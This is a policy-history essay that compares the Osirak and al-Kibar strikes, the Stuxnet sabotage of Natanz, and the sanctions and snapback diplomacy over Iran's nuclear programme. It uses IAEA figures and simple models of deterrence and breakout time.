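Three months after the bombing, Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, who had been in prison since 1979 on suspicion of links to the opposition. He told Jafar that Iraq needed something to deter Israel and should build it in secret. By Reiter's figures, the nuclear programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion.

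The programme's visibility changed as much as its size. Iraq considered leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Jafar advised against it. "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them," he told Saddam. Iraq stayed in, and inspectors kept visiting. They confirmed that Osirak was in ruins, while the new programme developed where they did not look. The raid helped the deception by letting Iraq suggest that its nuclear ambitions had ended with the reactor.

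Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, concludes from several new Iraqi sources that Iraq had no weapons programme for the raid to interrupt. In her account, the attack triggered a covert weapons programme "that did not previously exist". Fields quotes her study as calling the earlier effort "both directionless and disorganized". Lewis (2005), in *Osirak Revisited*, writes that the Iraqi scientists who published memoirs or gave interviews all said that Osirak was not part of a secret weapons programme and that the serious effort began in the days after the attack.

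Reiter, however, reports that Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon in December 1979, eighteen months before the raid. His source is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist whose reliability is fiercely disputed. Saddam's defector son-in-law called him a "professional liar", although some former American officials defended him. The scientists who say the raid started the programme have a stake in the question too, since people who worked on Saddam's bomb might well prefer to blame Israel. The jump in money and staff after the raid fits their accounts and is harder to dismiss, but Iraq was also fighting a long war with Iran in those years and had other reasons to want a bomb. Probably Saddam had wanted one for years, and the raid turned that wish into a large, organised effort.

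The raid also made Iraq's task harder, because without Osirak it turned mainly to enriching uranium, which required equipment and skills it lacked. France declined to rebuild the reactor, even though Saudi Arabia had agreed to help pay. In 1985 Iraq began planning a secret reactor, partly with components salvaged from Osirak, but dropped the project around 1988 before getting past theoretical studies. The Duelfer Report, from the American-led investigation of Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion, described much the same sequence. In the passage Lewis quotes, it states that the loss of Osirak and the failure to replace it "compelled the Iraqis to pursue a more clandestine uranium enrichment program" by the mid-1980s.

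### How much time Israel gained

Israelis and Americans who praise the raid usually point to January 1991, when a US-led coalition went to war with an Iraq that had no bomb. Former Israeli Prime Minister Ehud Barak said in 2002 that the raid had delayed Iraq by as much as 15 years. Ford, a US Air Force officer who interviewed Israeli policymakers, credits it with a delay of at least five to ten years.

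According to Reiter, Tamsett argues that by destroying the plutonium route, Israel forced Iraq onto the enrichment route, where it ran into problems it could not solve in time. This is plausible and fits Braut-Hegghammer's finding of a slower technical path. But Tamsett's estimate of 25 kg of plutonium a year is three times Israel's own estimate. Having enough plutonium for a bomb would also not have been sufficient, because in 1991 Iraqi scientists still had unsolved problems in designing the weapon itself. Iraq would therefore probably not have had a bomb in 1991 even if Israel had not bombed Osirak.

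By August 1990, though, Iraq was getting closer to a bomb. It had one working centrifuge, equipment for making more, and plans for a secret plant with 1,000 centrifuges. Jafar estimated that the plant would be ready by 1993 or 1994, when Iraq would have enough fissile material for one bomb, and that it could then make 10 kg of enriched uranium a year. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, expected Iraq to have enough for two bombs by 1995 and to be able to make enough for three a year by 1997. Fields thinks that Iraq could well have had a nuclear weapons capability by the middle or late 1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait. Braut-Hegghammer says that a decade after the raid Iraq stood "on the threshold" of that capability.

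Put simply, the chance that a state has a bomb by a given date is the probability w that its leaders make a serious attempt, times the probability s that a serious attempt succeeds by then. A strike may raise w, by convincing leaders that they need a deterrent, and lower s, by destroying plants. It reduces the chance of a bomb only if

(w after ÷ w before) < (s before ÷ s after)

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that without the raid there was a 40% chance that Saddam would make a serious attempt to build a bomb, and a 50% chance that such an attempt would succeed by some date in the 1990s. If the raid raised the chance of an attempt to 95% and lowered the chance of success to 30%, the overall chance of a bomb rose from 20% to about 29%. If Saddam was 90% likely to try anyway, the same raid lowered the overall chance from 45% to about 29%. Historians still argue about the disorganised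 Iraqi effort of 1980 because the weaker Saddam's commitment was before the raid, the more Israel harmed its own cause by strengthening it.

The formula also leaves out that a strike can make a weapons programme harder to locate. Before 1981 Israel at least knew which building to worry about. Lewis frames the choice as one between a plutonium reactor under safeguards and a secret enrichment programme, and writes that he would rather have the reactor. That seems right given what historians know now, although Begin had to choose without the Iraqi memoirs. Some in his government disputed the benefits of the raid, and *Striking Osirak*, a Jerusalem Post opinion article that defends the raid, says they were not wrong to predict that Iraq would try to re-establish its programme.

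Ford concludes that preventive strikes are useful mainly for delaying a weapons programme and drawing international attention. The delay is valuable only if somebody uses it, and outside governments largely wasted the one in Iraq. Iraqi buyers obtained centrifuge technology from West Germany during the 1980s, and intelligence services badly underestimated what Iraq was doing with it. The programme ended because Saddam invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed, which Israeli planners could not have counted on in 1981.

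### Syria's undeclared reactor

Syria never told the IAEA about its reactor, known as al-Kibar. The American intelligence community later assessed that North Korea had helped to build it. In the spring of 2007, Israel showed the United States its evidence of the reactor, and Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb the site.

Bush refused. In his memoirs he explained that American intelligence agencies had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because analysts had not found the other facilities one would need, particularly a reprocessing plant. He told Olmert that he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his agencies would say that it was building a weapon. Four years earlier he had invaded Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist, and he would have found it very hard to survive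 another such mistake politically.

Bush proposed instead to expose the reactor and demand that Syria dismantle it, with military force as a fallback. Israel feared that Syria would stall until the reactor was running. That fear was reasonable, because the IAEA cannot force its way into a site and the Security Council could have argued for months. But nobody tried diplomacy, so we don't know whether Syria would have agreed, and no inspector saw the reactor intact.

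Israel kept quiet after the raid, unlike in 1981, and did not publicly admit it until 2018. According to Bush, Olmert wanted secrecy to avoid forcing President Bashar al-Assad to retaliate. The reasoning was that Assad would look weak if Israel boasted and he didn't hit back, whereas silence would let him claim that little had happened. He also could hardly demand revenge for the reactor without admitting that he had built it.

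Syria did not retaliate, and Israel's silence about the raid may well have helped. It is impossible to be sure, because Assad also had a much weaker military than Israel and good reason to avoid a war he would lose. The silence also had a legal consequence, in that Israel offered no justification at the time and the Security Council never passed judgement on the raid as it had on the Osirak strike.

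### Inspecting the remains

The United States did not share its intelligence on al-Kibar with IAEA inspectors until April 2008, more than seven months after the Israeli raid. IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei criticised Washington for withholding the information, and Israel for using force before the agency could check the facts. By then Syria had demolished the remains of the building and put up another one over it.

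Syria allowed the IAEA to visit the site once, in June 2008. Inspectors took samples and found particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Syria suggested that the particles came from Israeli munitions, which the IAEA thought unlikely. That November, the IAEA reported that the destroyed building had shared features with a reactor, but that inspectors needed more access to reach a conclusion. Syria refused to let them return or visit three other places that might have been connected with the project. It denied conducting any undeclared nuclear work and continued to obstruct the investigation, according to *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (Davenport, 2026).

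In May 2011 the IAEA concluded, without that access, that the building was "very likely" to have been a reactor that Syria should have declared. The following month the Board of Governors voted 17 to six, with Russia and China against, to find Syria in non-compliance and report it to the Security Council. The Council discussed the case but took no action, and by then Syria was descending into civil war.

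The agency's investigation was still open when Assad fell in December 2024. Earlier that year, his government had let inspectors take samples at three locations allegedly connected with al-Kibar. Samples from one contained a significant number of processed uranium particles, The Jerusalem Post reported. In June 2025 the new president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, agreed to give the agency unrestricted access.

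The largest discovery came after Syria's new government told the IAEA, in a letter dated 17 July 2026, about a site the agency had not known of. Director General Rafael Grossi visited it in August. He said inspectors had to "tear down walls" and squeeze through narrow passages to reach the material hidden there, according to ABC News' *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026). The material was about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. The agency established that Syria itself had made some 55 tonnes of it into fuel rods, according to Murphy (2026), in *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*.

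Israel seems to have known about some of this earlier. Before Grossi's visit, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Israel had spent two years watching a place called "Site 99", where Israeli officials said Assad's government had stored material from the reactor project. An American official said it included yellowcake, a powder made from uranium ore. Inspectors measured uranium metal, mostly in finished rods, which is a much later stage of processing than yellowcake. Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026) reported that Grossi's visit followed American diplomacy that produced understandings with both Syria and Israel.

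Syria appears to have had enough uranium for a full first load of fuel. The American government said in 2008 that al-Kibar resembled North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, which holds about 50 tonnes of uranium metal. A reactor of that size makes roughly 6 kg of plutonium a year, a little less than one significant quantity. Al-Kibar was a far more convincing bomb project than Osirak, because its design suited plutonium production and no outsider could count its fuel.

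Excavation at al-Kibar itself uncovered cooling equipment consistent with a reactor. Grossi called the reactor "almost completed" and very efficient at producing material for weapons, but added that the intentions of the former government "cannot be judged", as Murphy reported on 7 September. His caution has some basis in the evidence, because the agency lists the reactor, a fuel fabrication plant and a fuel store as undeclared facilities, but not a reprocessing plant, whose absence had worried American analysts in 2007. It is hard to think of a peaceful reason to hide a reactor of this type in the desert, but there is still little evidence of the later steps towards a weapon.

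On 9 September 2026 the IAEA Board declared by consensus that Syria was no longer in non-compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board resolves issues over past Syrian nuclear activities*. The uranium will stay in Syria, where IAEA cameras will monitor it. Inspectors took 19 years after the raid to establish what Israel had bombed, and succeeded only after a change of government.

### Why the two raids had different effects

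The Iraqi and Syrian cases differ most clearly in detection. Osirak's location was publicly known, and Iraq would have had to cheat in front of French engineers, so inspection was a real but imperfect alternative to bombing. Routine inspection could not have helped at al-Kibar because the IAEA did not know the site existed. Israel or the United States would first have had to share its intelligence, and Syria would then have had to let inspectors in.

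Iraq also had oil money, trained scientists and foreign companies willing to sell it equipment, so Saddam could turn to centrifuges after losing a reactor. Syria was poorer and depended on North Korea, and investigators have not reported a second route to a bomb. Assad had also already committed himself by nearly finishing a secret reactor, so w was probably close to 100% before the raid and could hardly rise. Almost any damage to the project therefore reduced the chance of a Syrian bomb.

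The Algemeiner's *Turning a Page on Syria's Proliferation Past* credits Israel with denying Assad "a ready source of plutonium". That is a fair claim about 2007, but it is harder to say how much credit Israel deserves for Syria's later restraint. From 2011 Assad was fighting for survival, and Islamic State fighters overran much of the area around the reactor in 2014. He would have had great difficulty rebuilding there even if he had wanted to, though he kept the fuel behind walls for the rest of his rule. The war also strengthens the case for the raid in hindsight, because a plutonium reactor could have changed hands during the fighting.

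The highly enriched uranium fuel that France had supplied for Osirak also survived the raid and remained in Iraq under safeguards. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to extract the uranium for a weapon, but the Gulf War interrupted it. In both countries, Israel destroyed the reactor but left behind nuclear material that somebody still had to find or guard.

The two raids also gave other governments different reasons to admit or refuse inspectors. Israel bombed Osirak while it was under safeguards, which suggested that accepting them was no protection. It later bombed al-Kibar, which Syria had concealed, and that on its own should have made concealment look riskier. But a hostile neighbour of Israel could reasonably conclude from the two raids that Israel would bomb its reactor whether it was safeguarded or hidden, and would then put more effort into hiding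 or protecting its plants. Reiter and Ford both conclude that other states did this after Osirak, and that later strikes would therefore achieve less.

After the bombing, Syria had even less reason to cooperate, because inspectors could no longer save the reactor and anything they found would only prove that Assad had lied. In September 2026 Iran's delegation told the IAEA Board that one of the agency's deputy heads had acknowledged, at a briefing a week earlier, that past attacks had impeded access to the Syrian sites. Iran had an obvious interest in this argument, since it was keeping inspectors away from its own bombed plants at the time. Assad's refusals did far more to block the inquiry than the rubble did. Still, inspectors did not properly examine the reactor's cooling system until they helped to dig it up in August 2026.

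## Covert sabotage and the Stuxnet case

Israel kept quiet after the Syrian raid, which gave Assad a way to avoid retaliating. A state that uses sabotage seeks the same benefit without an air strike. As a means of enforcing a limit, sabotage is damage that the responsible government can plausibly deny, that stays within the targeted programme, and that comes without an ultimatum. The best-known peacetime case is the Stuxnet attack on Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz.

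### What secrecy gains and what it costs

A machine that breaks for no obvious reason puts a government under much less pressure to retaliate than an air raid does. Even leaders who suspect foreign sabotage can call the loss an accident if they would rather not fight. The technology analyst James Lewis argues in *In Defense of Stuxnet* (2012) that not every act of sabotage counts as an act of war, which leaves the victim some choice about what to call it.

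The same secrecy makes sabotage a poor threat. In *An Ounce of (Virtual) Prevention?* (2017), John Arquilla distinguishes covert attacks, which the attacker can plausibly deny, from clandestine ones, which the victim does not notice. A clandestine attack cannot deter anyone. Engineers who believe they have a bad batch of bearings will order better ones, and their government learns nothing about the consequences of continuing its program. After a covert attack, leaders know they have an enemy but have to guess who it is, what it objects to and whether giving in would satisfy it.

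A covert attacker cannot easily tell its target what would end the attacks. A threat works only if the target believes that complying will stop the harm, and a government that denies an attack can hardly promise to stop. It could make the promise privately, but that would mean admitting the attack to its victim. Natanz was under IAEA inspection at the time, so the sabotage gave Iran no reason to expect better treatment for letting inspectors in.

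A victim that discovers a clandestine attack learns that it has something to fear, but it can also repair the weakness the attacker used. Arquilla therefore calls digital weapons "wasting assets" and suggests long campaigns that use a series of different weapons. One of his models is the Allied effort against a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water, which Germany needed for a reactor. The first commando raid failed. Norwegian resistance fighters then did damage that took months to repair, and bombers disrupted production without ending it. In February 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry carrying the remaining heavy water towards Germany, and more than a dozen Norwegian passengers died. Kurt Diebner, a leading German atomic scientist, later called the loss of heavy water the main reason Germany never had a working reactor.

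Britain was already at war with Germany, so it did not have to worry about provoking a war. In peacetime, each further attack makes the culprit easier to identify, a risk that Arquilla acknowledges.

Open threats have a different drawback, because they give the other side time to prepare. In October 2009 Iran told the IAEA that it had begun a second enrichment plant, at Fordow, because Natanz was "among the targets threatened with military attacks". This may have been partly an excuse, since satellite images showed construction well before 2007, when Iran said the project had started, and Iran told inspectors about the plant only in September 2009. But a spare plant is a sensible response to a threat of bombing, and a government that does not know it is under attack has no such reason to build one.

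### The attack on Natanz

Natanz is a largely underground plant that began enriching uranium in 2007. Iran had declared it to the IAEA but was running it despite Security Council resolutions ordering Iran to stop. The centrifuges were arranged in groups called cascades, usually with 164 machines each. Malicious code made some of these centrifuges fail.

Most analysts date the main damage to late 2009 and early 2010. Langner (2013) reports in *Stuxnet's Secret Twin* that an earlier, subtler version had infected Iranian control systems as early as 2007. A computer security firm announced the discovery of Stuxnet in July 2010. That November, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that there had been an attack but said that Iran had quickly contained it.

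No government had claimed the operation. The New York Times reported in January 2011 that Israel had tested the software, and in June 2012 that President Obama had ordered the attacks sped up under an American programme called Olympic Games. Arquilla, writing several years later, still thought nobody had proved beyond a reasonable doubt who was responsible. The usual view is nevertheless that the United States and Israel were, and the rest of this account assumes it.

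### What the inspectors counted

Iran had good reason to play down the damage, and the suspected attackers did not comment. The remaining source was the IAEA, whose inspectors visited the plant regularly and reported each quarter on how many centrifuges it held and how much uranium it had enriched. The table combines figures from Albright and Shire's *Centrifuge and LEU increases; access to Arak reactor denied* (2009), the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) and its follow-up reports of February 2010 and February 2011, and the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2010), which reprints the IAEA's report of November 2010.

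| Date of count | Centrifuges installed | Cascades enriching uranium | Low-enriched uranium produced since 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About June 2009 | 7,052 | 30 | 1,339 kg |
| November 2009 | 8,692 | 24 | 1,763 kg |
| End of January 2010 | 8,610 | 23 | 2,065 kg |
| November 2010 | 8,426 | 29 | 3,183 kg |
| February 2011 | 53 cascades | 31 | 3,606 kg |

The weights are for uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges process. They include Iran's estimates of what it had produced since the inspectors' last yearly inventory, which was almost a year earlier for the November 2009 figure. The February 2011 total contained roughly 83 kg of uranium-235, a little over the IAEA's significant quantity for low-enriched uranium.

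Between November 2009 and January 2010, the number of installed centrifuges fell by only 82. This net figure leaves out most of the damage, because Iran was replacing machines almost as fast as it removed them. The damage was partly visible in the January count, by which time Iran had disconnected centrifuges in 11 cascades, emptied another completely and begun to empty one more. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, inferred that Iran had replaced about 1,000 machines.

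The IAEA's cameras, placed at the plant's doors to guard against cheating, supplied better evidence. They recorded workers carrying out many crates of broken equipment. In *Iran Nuclear Facility Recovers From Cyberattack* (2011), the Washington Post's Joby Warrick reported that European diplomats with access to the agency's files put the number of removed machines at 900 to 1,000. The journalist Kim Zetter (2011) reported later estimates of 1,000 to 2,000.

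Stuxnet did not cause all of these losses. Iran's centrifuges were unreliable, and Zetter estimates that Iran normally replaced up to 10% a year, or about 800 machines, which would be about 400 over six months. After subtracting those 400, the attack may account for only 500 or 600 of the losses on the diplomats' count, or about 1,600 on the highest estimate.

The inspectors could not say why the machines had failed. Their job was to track nuclear material, and they had no right to demand an explanation for broken equipment. Iran told them that the machines had stood idle and needed refurbishing. The case that Stuxnet broke the machines therefore rests on timing and on what security companies found in the software. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, calls the evidence of its impact circumstantial and inconclusive. The number of operating cascades had dropped from 30 to 24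 by early November 2009, before most of the recorded removals of machines. The drop may have been an early effect of the attack or ordinary trouble with bad machines.

The uranium figures are more reliable because inspectors checked them each autumn by measuring the whole inventory at Natanz. From November 2008 to November 2009, the plant produced about 2.6 kg of low-enriched uranium a day. Over the next eleven months, which include the worst of the known damage, it produced about 4.0 kg a day. Iran estimated that output then averaged 4.2 kg a day until early February 2011, even though inspectors had found no cascades running on 16 November 2010. Output rose while fewer cascades were working than at the June 2009 peak, because Iran was getting more from each machine.

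The attack may have slowed the plant's expansion. Iran added more than 1,600 centrifuges between June and November 2009, but the total fell slightly over the following year. Albright and two colleagues concluded in a February 2011 report, quoted by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, that Stuxnet had delayed the expansion but not the build-up of enriched uranium.

The lost machines may also have been harder to replace than the production figures suggest. In a passage quoted by the Iran Times, the same report estimated that Iran might have materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges of this type. With 9,000 installed and about 1,000 already worn out, that would have left enough for 2,000 to 5,000 more. Losing 1,000 would have used up between a fifth and a half of this reserve, at a time when sanctions made new materials hard to buy. But nobody outside Iran could check the estimate. Since early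 2008 Iran had not answered the IAEA's requests to visit places connected with making centrifuges, so inspectors could count only the machines in the plant, not the spares.

If the earlier version of Stuxnet that Langner describes was already breaking machines in 2007 or 2008, some of the "normal" breakage was sabotage too, and comparing 2010 with earlier years understates how effective the whole operation was.

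Iran's managers knew that foreign governments read the inspectors' reports. The managers worked frantically to replace the lost machines and were "determined that the IAEA's reports would not show any drop", one diplomat told Warrick. The suspected attackers could learn from the same reports roughly what they had achieved. An inspected state could easily come to see inspectors as assessing damage for its enemies, but Iran continued to let them into Natanz after Stuxnet. They carried out a full inventory there in October 2010, and Iran accepted several new inspectors that year, while still refusing others with long experience of its programme.

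### Did it prevent a bombing?

Arquilla thinks that Stuxnet may have dissuaded Israel from bombing Iran as it had bombed Osirak, and that it gained time for the diplomacy that followed. Stuxnet could have dissuaded Israel only if Israeli leaders were close to a strike and held back partly because they had confidence in the sabotage. American pressure or doubts about what a raid could achieve might have been enough to stop them.

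There is a little evidence for the idea. The Israeli government had said that Iran was on the brink of a bomb, but in January 2011 Israel's outgoing intelligence chief estimated that Iran could not have one before 2015. An estimate like that could persuade a cabinet to wait. But his own service was suspected of the sabotage, so he may have been inclined to think it had worked. Other intelligence agencies believed that Iran could get a weapon in less than a year if it expelled the inspectors and rushed.

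If Arquilla is right, the effect came through what Israeli leaders believed, so the number of broken centrifuges hardly matters and the IAEA's figures can't settle the question. Israeli cabinet records might, but they are not public.

Iran accepted a temporary freeze on parts of its nuclear programme in November 2013, more than three years after Stuxnet damaged it. The total uranium Iran had enriched rose from 839 kg in 2008 to 8,271 kg in 2013, according to the Cato Institute, so Stuxnet had not kept the programme small. Stuxnet could have given diplomats extra years only by postponing an Israeli attack. Even then, sanctions may have done more to make Iran willing to negotiate.

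The political scientist Jon Lindsay was much more sceptical in a 2013 article in *Security Studies*. He thought that Stuxnet had at best produced "only a temporary slow-down" in enrichment, and that such weapons are so complex to build that they add only marginally to the power of already strong states. The production figures support his first point, unless Iran came much closer to running out of centrifuges than it appeared. His claim about complexity is also plausible, because the attackers needed highly detailed knowledge of Natanz and, if Langner is right, had been at work for years. But no budget is public, so nobody can compare the cost with the result.

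Lindsay and Arquilla also compare the operation with different alternatives, so they could both be right. Lindsay asks what it added to American and Israeli power, which seems to be not much. Arquilla compares it with an air raid, and very expensive software that delays a plant by a few months may still be worth the money if it replaces a war.

Arquilla and Lindsay differ more directly on anonymity. Arquilla believes that reactions were milder than they would have been after an air raid, and he stresses that nobody could prove who was responsible. Lindsay argues that cyberattacks are most attractive when deterrence is intact. His argument suggests another reason for the mild reaction, which is that the attackers kept their operation small because they feared what Iran might do after an open strike, and Iran avoided escalation because it was weaker. Iran's behaviour fits this explanation rather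 well. An Iranian official said in 2010 that "an electronic war has been launched against Iran", and the press soon named two suspects, yet Iran did not respond with open force. It may have responded with a cyberattack, since many experts blame Iran for Shamoon, a virus that later badly disrupted Saudi Arabia's oil industry.

Barzashka goes further than Lindsay and suggests that Stuxnet may have helped Iran on balance. Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013) summarises her argument that the attack revealed weaknesses that would otherwise have stayed hidden, and that the number of centrifuges then grew. The number did grow, but Iran had also been adding centrifuges quickly before the attack. To show a net benefit, she would need evidence that Iran's programme ended up stronger than it would have been without Stuxnet.

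Arquilla raises a similar worry, writing that Iran quadrupled its centrifuges after Stuxnet and became more determined to keep them. Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges installed by the end of 2013, roughly four times the number enriching uranium in late 2010 but only slightly more than twice the number installed at that time. Either way, one round of sabotage had not persuaded Iran to give up enrichment.

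Sabotage at Natanz resumed in July 2020. David Albright told The Intercept (2021) that a blackout there in April 2021 probably destroyed more centrifuges. Within days of the blackout, Iran began enriching uranium to 60% for the first time, and President Hassan Rouhani presented the step as an answer to the attack. That June, saboteurs struck a workshop at Karaj that made centrifuge parts. Iran removed the IAEA's cameras from the building, suggested that the attackers might have used them, and did not let the agency install new ones until December.

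## Sanctions and conditional relief in Iran

A saboteur who denies everything cannot tell the victim what would make the damage stop. A government that imposes sanctions can say so openly. Sanctions are a bargain with two halves, the cost that a state bears while it refuses and the relief it can expect if it complies. Let C be the harm that relief would end, p the chance that the relief will arrive and last, and V the value that leaders place on whatever they must give up. Complying is the better choice when

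p × C > V

Doubling the pressure therefore helps no more than doubling the credibility of the relief, and if leaders think p is close to zero, no amount of pressure is enough. In Iran's case, other governments spent years raising C before they did much about V or p.

### Pressure and centrifuges, 2006 to 2013

The Security Council adopted six resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme between 2006 and 2010. The first, in July 2006, ordered Iran to suspend enrichment. Resolution 1737, that December, banned the supply of nuclear and missile technology and froze the foreign assets of listed people and companies. In 2007 and 2008 the Council banned Iran's arms exports, imposed travel bans and encouraged states to inspect suspicious cargo. Resolution 1929, in June 2010, banned the sale of tanks, warplanes and other heavy weapons to Iran and created a panel of experts to report violations. Russia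 and China voted for all six, perhaps because none of them barred Iran from selling oil.

The United States and the European Union targeted Iran's oil exports in 2012. Under a new American law, foreign banks that handled Iran's oil payments could lose access to the US financial system, unless their home countries kept cutting their purchases of Iranian oil. Measures like this, which punish third parties for dealing with the target, are called secondary sanctions. The EU banned imports of Iranian oil and barred European companies from insuring the tankers that carried it. SWIFT, the Belgian network that banks use to send payment instructions, disconnected many Iranian banks.

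The table compares Iran's oil exports with its number of centrifuges. The centrifuge figures are rounded from the IAEA's November reports on the Natanz and Fordow enrichment plants. The oil figures are approximate yearly averages, and published estimates differ by several hundred thousand barrels a day, especially for 2012.

| Year | Centrifuges installed | Crude oil exports (barrels a day) |
|---|---|---|
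| 2007 | 3,000 | 2.5 million |
| 2009 | 8,700 | 2.3 million |
| 2011 | 8,400 | 2.5 million |
| 2012 | 13,200 | 1.5 million |
| 2013 | 19,100 | 1.1 million |

The UN measures hardly affected oil income, and Iran nearly tripled its centrifuges between 2007 and 2009. The 2012 measures more than halved oil exports, and Iran more than doubled its centrifuges. The number of installed centrifuges may overstate how badly sanctions failed, particularly the 2012 ones, because only about 10,000 of the 19,100 were enriching uranium in late 2013. Iran may have installed many of the others partly to trade away in negotiations.

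Meanwhile the economy shrank and the currency lost more than half its value. In June 2013 Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to get the sanctions eased, and in November his government accepted a temporary freeze on parts of the programme. In return Iran received $4.2 billion of its own blocked oil money in instalments over six months. Some instalments depended on the IAEA confirming that Iran had diluted part of its most highly enriched uranium.

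### How the 2015 deal worked

Iran and six powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany) reached the permanent deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, in July 2015. Its main limits on enrichment were as follows.

| | Before the talks | Limit under the deal | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges | About 19,000 installed | 6,104 installed, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium | 10 years |
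| Enrichment level | Up to 20% | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | Several tonnes | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Fordow, the plant inside a mountain | Enriching | No enrichment | 15 years |

The American negotiators' aim was to lengthen breakout time from two or three months to about a year. Breakout time T depends on the enrichment work still needed for one bomb's worth of uranium, W, the number of centrifuges n, and the work s that each does in a year:

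T = W ÷ (n × s)

Before the deal, Iran had so much low-enriched uranium that W was only about 1,300 separative work units. Iran's standard centrifuge does perhaps 0.9 units a year, so 10,000 of them would have needed about seven or eight weeks, plus some time to rearrange the plant. Cutting the centrifuges to 5,060 without reducing the stock would have extended this to about 15 weeks. With the stock also cut to 300 kg, Iran would have had to start mostly from natural uranium, raising W to about 4,400 units and T to just under a year. Removing uranium therefore added most of the extra time, although the cut in centrifuges is the better-known concession.

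A long breakout time at Natanz would not help if Iran built a second plant in secret. The deal therefore let inspectors monitor, for 20 years, the workshops that made centrifuge parts and, for 25 years, the supply of uranium ore concentrate, so that a secret plant would also have needed secret suppliers. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, and any dispute over access to a suspect site had to end within 24 days.

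Iran had to act before it got sanctions relief. It removed its surplus centrifuges, shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of its unfinished Arak reactor with concrete. On 16 January 2016 the IAEA reported that it had verified every required step, and the United States and the EU lifted their main oil and banking sanctions the same day. Iran's government, unusually, had a strong financial reason to want inspectors to see everything, because it could not sell its oil freely until they had verified its compliance.

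### A veto turned round

Lifting the UN sanctions was risky for Western governments because Russia or China could veto any resolution to restore them if Iran later cheated. The negotiators therefore agreed on a procedure, known as snapback, in which the Security Council would vote on whether to continue the relief. According to UN News (2025), Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, let any participant notify the Council of "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted, and if it adopted none, the old sanctions returned automatically.

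Any permanent member of the Security Council could restore the sanctions by vetoing a resolution to continue the relief, and Russia and China could not stop another member from doing so. The lawyer Mohammadhossein Sedehi calls this power a "reverse veto" in *UN Sanctions on Iran* (2026).

Snapback could also only restore all the UN sanctions at once. Iran stated in the deal that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop carrying out its commitments. Any country that used snapback therefore had to expect that ending the sanctions relief would also end the nuclear limits and the extra inspections. This made snapback a reasonable threat against major cheating but a poor response to a small breach. The right to use it would expire on 18 October 2025.

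### The American withdrawal and Iran's response

On 8 May 2018 President Trump took the United States out of the deal. The IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments, and the worst excesses it had recorded were two small overruns in Iran's stock of heavy water. Trump's objections, which did not depend on Iran having broken the deal, were that the main limits would expire, that the deal did not cover missiles, and that Iran was using its income to arm allied militias.

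By November 2018 the United States had reimposed its sanctions. European governments opposed them, but European companies left Iran anyway because they stood to lose far more in the American market than in Iran. By most estimates, Iran's oil exports fell from more than two million barrels a day in early 2018 to less than half a million by late 2019. The deal's snapback provision let Western governments restore UN sanctions if Iran cheated, but Iran had no comparable protection if the United States withdrew, and its only real means of retaliation was to enrich more uranium.

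Iran waited a year while Europe tried and failed to replace the lost trade. Iran then broke the limits one at a time, announcing each step in advance. In July 2019 it exceeded the 300 kg limit on its stockpile of enriched uranium and then the 3.67% enrichment limit. In November it resumed enrichment at Fordow. It began enriching to 20% in January 2021 and to 60% that April. The IAEA confirmed these steps as they happened because its inspectors were still in the plants.

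In February 2021 Iran cut back inspections by no longer applying the Additional Protocol or the deal's extra monitoring. Two years later a senior Pentagon official estimated that Iran could make enough material for one bomb in about 12 days.

The Trump administration tried to trigger snapback in August 2020, but 13 of the Council's 15 members refused to recognise the attempt, largely because the United States had left the deal. That left the decision to Britain, France and Germany.

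### The snapback of September 2025

The three European governments notified the Council on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the right expired and two months after Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. They offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its safeguards obligations and dealt with its highly enriched uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said Iran had made workable proposals of its own.

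On 19 September, four Security Council members voted to continue the relief, nine voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations. A week later, Russia and China tried and failed to extend the relief by six months, and the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September. RFE/RL's *Last-Minute Bid By Russia, China To Give Iran 6 More Months Fails* (2025) lists the restored measures as an arms embargo, limits on missile work, asset freezes, travel bans and a ban on enrichment and reprocessing.

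Russia, China and Iran deny that the UN sanctions were restored. Sedehi sets out their argument that the deal required a complaint to go through a joint commission, then foreign ministers, then possibly an advisory board, and that the Europeans skipped these stages. The three countries also argue that the Europeans could not invoke a deal they had failed to honour themselves, having followed the American sanctions instead of protecting trade with Iran. On this view, the sanctions ended when Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025.

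The wording of the resolution favours the Europeans, because the snapback paragraph requires only a notification. The argument about skipped stages depends on reading that paragraph together with the deal annexed to the resolution. But the Europeans are in a weak position to dismiss that argument because, as Sedehi notes, they once used it themselves to reject Iran's claim that the American withdrawal entitled it to cut back its commitments.

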